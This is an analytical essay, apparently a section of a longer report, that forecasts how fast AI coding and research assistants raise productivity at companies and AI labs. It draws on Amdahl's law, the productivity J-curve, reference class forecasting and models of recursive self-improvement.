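Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them (30%) writing code. An agent that makes coding eight times faster cuts those 12 hours to 1.5. The other 28 hours, spent on meetings, reviews, design and finding out what customers want, don't change. She now does a week's work in 29.5 hours, which makes her about 1.36 times faster.

The 30% is an assumption. The share varies with the job and the company, and the answer depends on it heavily:

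| Coding as a share of the work | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 8 times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.58 | 3.33 |

If an AI system speeds up 30% of the work eightfold, making that part instant adds little to overall productivity. Extending the eightfold speedup to 50% of the work adds much more, so a system that can also test, review or write documentation is worth more to a company than one that only codes faster.

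Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but Chen and Stratton's firms show that it may grow. If our engineer spends eight of her 28 other hours on reviews, and reviews take 50% longer because there is more code to read, her week's work takes 33.5 hours and she is only 1.19 times as fast. If reviews take 18.5 hours, she gains no time.

The law can also underestimate the gain. It assumes that an engineer does the week's tasks one after another, but an agent can write code while the engineer is in a meeting or reviewing something else, as METR's developers found when they tried to record their hours. Because the law also assumes that the work stays the same, it leaves out extra tasks such as Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic.

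### The J-curve

Review queues explain why a gain is small, but not why it would arrive late. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer an explanation for the delay in their work on the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a major technology, it also has to retrain people and redesign processes. This is an investment, but official statistics mostly don't count it as output. Staff who spend a day a week rewriting the company's procedures seem to be producing less, so measured productivity dips below its true level. Later, the new procedures help produce goods that the statistics do count. Because the statistics left out the investment, measured productivity then rises above its true level.

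Google's volunteers made this kind of investment when they spent years spreading automated testing. Their hours counted as a cost immediately, but the benefits came in releases by later teams.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide for managers, uses the same curve in a slightly different sense. DORA expects a real fall in performance, which it attributes to learning the tools, checking their output, and adapting testing and approval to a larger volume of code. InfoQ (2026) reports that in DORA's worked example, the investment pays for itself in about eight months and returns 39%. DORA calls such results a "high-uncertainty estimate" and considers the depth and length of the dip unpredictable.

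The measured effect depends heavily on when researchers look. If a team's monthly output falls from 100 to 90 for six months and then rises to 115, a study of the first six months finds a 10% loss, a study of the whole year finds a 2.5% gain, and a study that begins in month seven finds a 15% gain. The team makes up its lost output by the end of month ten.

The J-curve is also convenient for companies that sell the technology, such as Google Cloud, because during the dip a tool that will eventually raise output looks the same as one that never will. A manager who accepts the curve without setting a date by which output should recover can't tell if the purchase was a mistake.

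Some of the evidence looks like the start of a J-curve. In DORA's surveys, AI use was associated with slower delivery in 2024 and faster delivery in 2025. METR measured a slowdown in early 2025 but thinks AI was probably speeding developers up a year later. At the customer-support company, developers' output kept growing for nine months after they first used AI.

Better models could have produced the same rise without any learning or reorganisation. Demirer and colleagues found that coding gains followed the timing of major model launches, which favours that explanation for the code itself. Microsoft's early users of command-line agents merged 24% more pull requests than forecast over four months. They showed no initial dip, but a count of pull requests would miss a dip in the value of the work.

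Developers, by contrast, have reported smaller time savings. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed much less friction in their work than before AI. Developers may have become more realistic about their savings, or they may now spend the saved time checking agents' work. Because METR's developers misjudged their own speed by so much, the drop is better evidence of a change in expectations than of a change in output.

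By early 2026, code output had risen, releases had risen modestly, and any gain in finished work inside companies was too small to detect. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, about 13 months after Anthropic released its preview of Claude Code. If companies need roughly the five years that Google spent on automated testing, most of the benefit would come later.

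## Whether these rollouts are a fair guide to AI research assistants

Google's five years of work on automated testing can help forecast an AI lab's progress only if adopting a research assistant resembles adopting automated tests. Forecasters have a method for using numbers from past cases, but its known weakness matters a lot here.

### Choosing the past cases

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school course on decision-making. Its members guessed the course would take 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then thought back to similar teams. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in a 1993 paper on business forecasts. They called an estimate based on the details of a plan the inside view, and an estimate based on how similar plans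 turned out the outside view.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the costs of large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a group of similar past projects, measures how widely their results varied, and places the new project within that range. In his 2004 guidance for British transport planners, Flyvbjerg advised adding 40% to a rail budget if they could accept an even chance of overspending, and 57% if they could accept only a one-in-five chance.

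There are dozens of comparable railways with recorded costs, but even a railway belongs to more than one group. It might also be a city's first tram line, or a contractor's last job before bankruptcy. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every event belongs to many classes, that its probability depends on the class, and that none of the main theories of probability avoids the problem. An AI research assistant fits at least four classes from the earlier cases:

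| What the assistant might count as | Past case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A better version of a tool people already use | Customers switching to Anthropic's newest model | Up to 2 months |
| A coding tool that engineers can ignore | Google's code completion | About 2 years |
| Infrastructure that everyone depends on | Google's Piper | About 4 years |
| A new way of working | Automated testing at Google | About 5 years |

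All four descriptions are accurate, and the longest time among them is 30 times the shortest. To choose between them, a forecaster has to ask what caused the delays and whether the same causes would delay a lab.

### Why a lab might be just as slow

Some of the companies in these cases, including Google and Meta, also run AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic hire similar engineers and have met similar obstacles. Researchers have to trust an assistant before they rely on it. Google's engineers, for example, accepted more completions once a filter removed suggestions that didn't compile. Labs also have to decide what an assistant may access, which Capital One did badly. Somebody has to review the extra code, and review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. In most of the cases, gains also lagged behind use.

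Narayanan and Kapoor give a general reason to expect such delays. In their guide on AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain between a more capable model and its effect on society, with the benefits and risks arising when people deploy the model. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of keeping it are plain. They think better models can't remove the kind of obstacles that keep such technology in use, so they don't treat recursive self-improvement as central and barely mentioned it in the original essay.

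Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if models keep improving quickly. When some readers warmed to this view after GPT-5's disappointing launch, Narayanan and Kapoor told them they might have misunderstood it. By the same logic, a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against the view. They concede that new AI features reach everyone at once, whereas in the 1990s people waited years for cheaper computers and faster connections and learned to use the internet in the meantime. But they think removing that wait has sped up diffusion only slightly, because habits and organisations still have to change.

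Much of this argument concerns the wider economy and applies poorly to a lab. The guide cites a survey in which about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors must consider malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation, whereas a researcher who lets an agent run a bad experiment usually loses some chip time. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance and old systems among the reasons that deployment takes time, but adds that this applies more to industry than to models improving in labs.

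Developers also learn from use more quickly in an AI lab. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now "learn by doing", so slow adoption holds back further invention. That is a serious limit for a hospital tool, whose developers may wait months for results, but the people who build Codex at OpenAI can ask colleagues what went wrong that morning.

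The need to reorganise work does carry over to AI research assistants. Arpitrage's *AI*, a set of lecture notes for a finance course, describes a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. The researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganised production around AI, and those start-ups found 44% more uses for it. Start-ups have few old systems and little bureaucracy, so their difficulty was probably knowing where AI would help. A lab's researchers face the same difficulty with each new model. The experiment suggests that sharing examples is an easy remedy, though finding more uses doesn't necessarily mean producing more.

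### Why a lab might be faster

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the essay. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account in the guide, he treated recursive self-improvement as a crux of the disagreement and was surprised that they said so little about it. They answered that he was largely talking past them. Both sides can be right, because hospitals could take decades to adopt AI even if the lab that makes it adopts it in two years.

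In Second Thoughts, Newman reduces the slow view to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to keep supervising AI even when it is tempting to stop. In a lab, a few managers make that choice and can change it within a week. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, as AI takes over research work. By August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. That growth is fast, but counting workers by running time tends to overstate their number.

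Five differences might make a lab faster than the companies in the cases, and the cases offer some evidence on each.

**An AI lab builds its own research assistant and can change it.** Owning a tool helped companies fix it. When longer code suggestions disrupted Meta's engineers, its team fixed the problem within a few months. Ownership did much less to change how people worked. Google's engineers ignored the results from the Unit Test Framework, which Google had built itself. LinkedIn's move to Azure stalled even though Microsoft owned both, and the official reason was that outside customers needed the capacity. An AI lab's customers and researchers compete for chips in the same way.

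**The tool improves during the rollout.** The improvement clearly speeds up use. Google's engineers accepted more code completions mainly because the completions got better. But researchers who have learned which experiments they can safely give to one model have to check again when a new model arrives.

**The tool can do part of its own integration.** Of the five differences, this is probably the most important for infrastructure. Google, Facebook and Microsoft spent two to four years preparing to change version control, and much of that time went on writing software, which agents now do well. Google's developers estimated that AI halved the time a code migration took. At Bloomberg, though, teams were slow to merge changes that software had written for them. A lab can also ask its agents to write the system that restricts what agents may do, but it would be unwise to let the agents approve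 that system.

**Nothing old has to be switched off.** A lab can start using AI research assistants at once, because it doesn't need to convert records as Netflix did. But companies that removed the old system moved nearly everyone quickly, and a lab can't remove the option of doing experiments by hand. Up to a fifth of developers at the customer-support company never adopted AI tools, despite the company's target. Some holdouts at a lab may do little harm, unless experiments need their approval.

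**Competition is intense.** Newman suggests that early adopters could beat more cautious rivals, much as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. Technologik thinks people are too quick to cite "competitive pressures" when dismissing delays. American railways competed too, yet they took nine years on average to go from 10% to 90% diesel. Competition also rewards measurable output, and the customer-support company hit its target for merged pull requests while human review declined. A lab under pressure may start using AI research assistants heavily sooner but take longer to get reliable research from them.

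These differences shorten the time a lab needs to start using an assistant and to build the infrastructure it runs on, but none of them clearly shortens the time people need to learn to supervise it.

### Use has spread, and absorption has only begun

The old rollouts, including Mondrian, no longer add much to estimates of how quickly people adopt AI research assistants, because the labs have published how quickly their own staff did. OpenAI's researchers and Anthropic's engineers both reached heavy use in little more than a year. A forecast based on Google's two years for code completion would have been slightly too slow, and one based on the five years for automated testing would have been far too slow.

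Absorption, by contrast, may be at an early stage. METR tentatively attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI. If that is correct, some of the gain already shows in the lab's main output. But staff told METR that the gain came mainly from people working with AI, and OpenAI's clearest example of reorganisation is a few teams whose office hours emptied. Google went through a similar stage with testing. Its web server team halved emergency releases within a year of requiring tests, but the practice took about five years to spread through the company.

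An observation from one lab can't show where the process will stop. Past cases are still useful for understanding the later part of a rollout, particularly delays caused by people learning to check work and agreeing on new rules. They are less useful for delays caused by writing software, because AI has changed how long that takes.

### How much a delay would matter

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how much AI must help research for acceleration to become self-sustaining, meaning that AI capabilities grow faster and faster even if the lab adds no people or chips. A lab can speed up without meeting this condition, for example by buying more chips while its AI assistants help somewhat.

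Their model has a loop. Better algorithms, which get the same capability from less computing power, make AI more capable. More capable AI adds research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself when

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The researchers set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year. They set the third term at 6.5, meaning that algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient add 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point.

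Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If staff had gained nothing from AI then and were four times as productive by spring 2026, as Anthropic's survey suggested, each point multiplied their productivity by the sixteenth root of four, or 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be strengthening.

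At the threshold, a 16-point rise would make research effort about 11.7 times as large. Anthropic's staff later said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive, but this does not establish that the threshold was met. They were using a newer model, which presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so their gain reflects a larger rise in score. They were also judging their own tasks, which are only part of research effort.

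The result depends heavily on the first term. Cunningham and his co-authors list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending partly on the size of the models and on whether the estimate covers only the early stage of training. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year. Changing these inputs gives very different thresholds:

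| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 6 times | 25% |

The 9% estimate passes only in the third row, so the conclusion that the loop is too weak is less certain than it appears from the single threshold. The researchers also call the calculation very rough, and it combines a 2024 estimate of the growth rate for algorithms with a 2026 productivity survey.

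Absorption affects the middle term. Suppose a new model could add 15% to research effort for every point it gains, but a lab has reorganised only enough to get 9%. The loop is then too weak this year, but it could become strong enough later without a better model. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues define work as automatable when AI can match human researchers at the same cost, but note that people might still do it because of slow diffusion or regulation.

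Some limits would remain even in a lab that had fully reorganised. By one estimate, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so faster researchers may end up waiting for chips. AI may also improve only some algorithms. If two processes each use half of a training run's computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the run still needs 55% of the original computing power. Another tenfold improvement to the same process brings that down only to 50.5%. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so they expect spurts of progress that may stall. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real but argues that it doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

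### A forecast by kind of task

Comparing the whole assistant to a single class of tools would give a poor forecast of its adoption, because its tasks resemble different tools. Some are like accepting a suggested line of code, some need new infrastructure, and some require researchers to work in a way nobody has before.

| Kind of task | Examples | Past cases | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like code completion | Drafting experiment code, fixing errors, making charts | 1mg, OpenAI's researchers, Claude Code at Anthropic, code completion at Google | 6 months to 2 years |
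| Like a system migration | Starting, watching and stopping experiments without a person | Google's test platform, Facebook's Mercurial, Windows on Git, Piper | 2 to 4 years |
| Like a new practice | Supervising many agents, deciding which results to trust, choosing what to run next | Facebook's website releases, Capital One's cloud services, automated testing at Google | 1 to 5 years |

The ranges run roughly from the shortest case to the longest, counted from when a lab first has an assistant that can do the task. If a new case were a random draw from the same class as *n* earlier ones, it would fall outside their range with probability 2/(*n* + 1), which is 50% with three cases and 40% with four. The true chance is probably higher, because companies rarely publish failures and the new case may not belong to the same class.

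The leading labs have mostly finished moving the first group of tasks to AI models. When they release a better model, researchers can probably switch these tasks to it within two months, as paying customers did with Anthropic's models.

For the second group, the range should be shorter than the two to four years the old cases suggest. If agents halve the work, as Google's developers estimated for code migrations, it becomes one to two years. Researchers at OpenAI began using agents heavily in early 2026, so a lab that started building then would finish between early 2027 and early 2028. Security could delay this. OpenAI's teams had to rebuild workflows in the summer of 2026 after the company added restrictions, and labs have to limit agents more carefully as agents become able to do more unattended.

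Supervising agents is the hardest to forecast, but the labs' rapid hiring favours fast adoption. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, people hired in the past year make up half to two-thirds of the company, and more if anyone leaves. Google spread automated testing partly by teaching it to new engineers, who soon outnumbered the old ones. A lab that keeps growing this fast could spread a new practice in a year or two.

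However, Google's volunteers already knew how to write a good test. Nobody yet knows how one person can best supervise 50 research agents, so the labs have to invent the practice before they can teach it. Fagan took three and a half years to refine code inspections. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats coordinating many agents as a technology in its own right, one that may matter much more once AI makes other research inputs plentiful. Three years is a reasonable central guess for this group, but a lab could easily take longer, since many companies still hadn't adopted Fagan's inspections after thirty years.

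Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week contains 16 hours of tasks like completion, 10 hours of running experiments and 14 hours of judging results and planning. The assistant eventually makes the first two kinds of work four times faster and the third 1.5 times faster. These numbers are invented, but they show how the stages add up:

- **After the first group:** the week's work takes 28 hours, so she is 1.4 times as fast.
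- **After the second:** it takes 20.5 hours, and she is almost twice as fast.
- **After the third:** it takes about 16 hours, and she is 2.5 times as fast.

The gains may not arrive this evenly. Arpitrage's notes describe a model of production in which AI does well when a firm can group easy steps into one long chain, and badly when easy and hard steps alternate. In a six-step experiment, the work changes hands five times if AI does every other step, but only once if AI does the first five and a person judges the result. Each time, somebody has to explain what was done and check it. Permission to start an experiment is a small step, but if the AI lacks it, a researcher has to interrupt the chain. The second group could therefore account for more of the gain than its 10 hours suggest.

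Sorting by task also assumes that a job is the sum of its tasks. Narayanan's slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give a reason to doubt this. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasts now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doesn't think this is because radiologists still beat AI at some skill. If research is like radiology, a lab could hand every task in the table to AI and still depend on its researchers, and the range for the third group would be too short.
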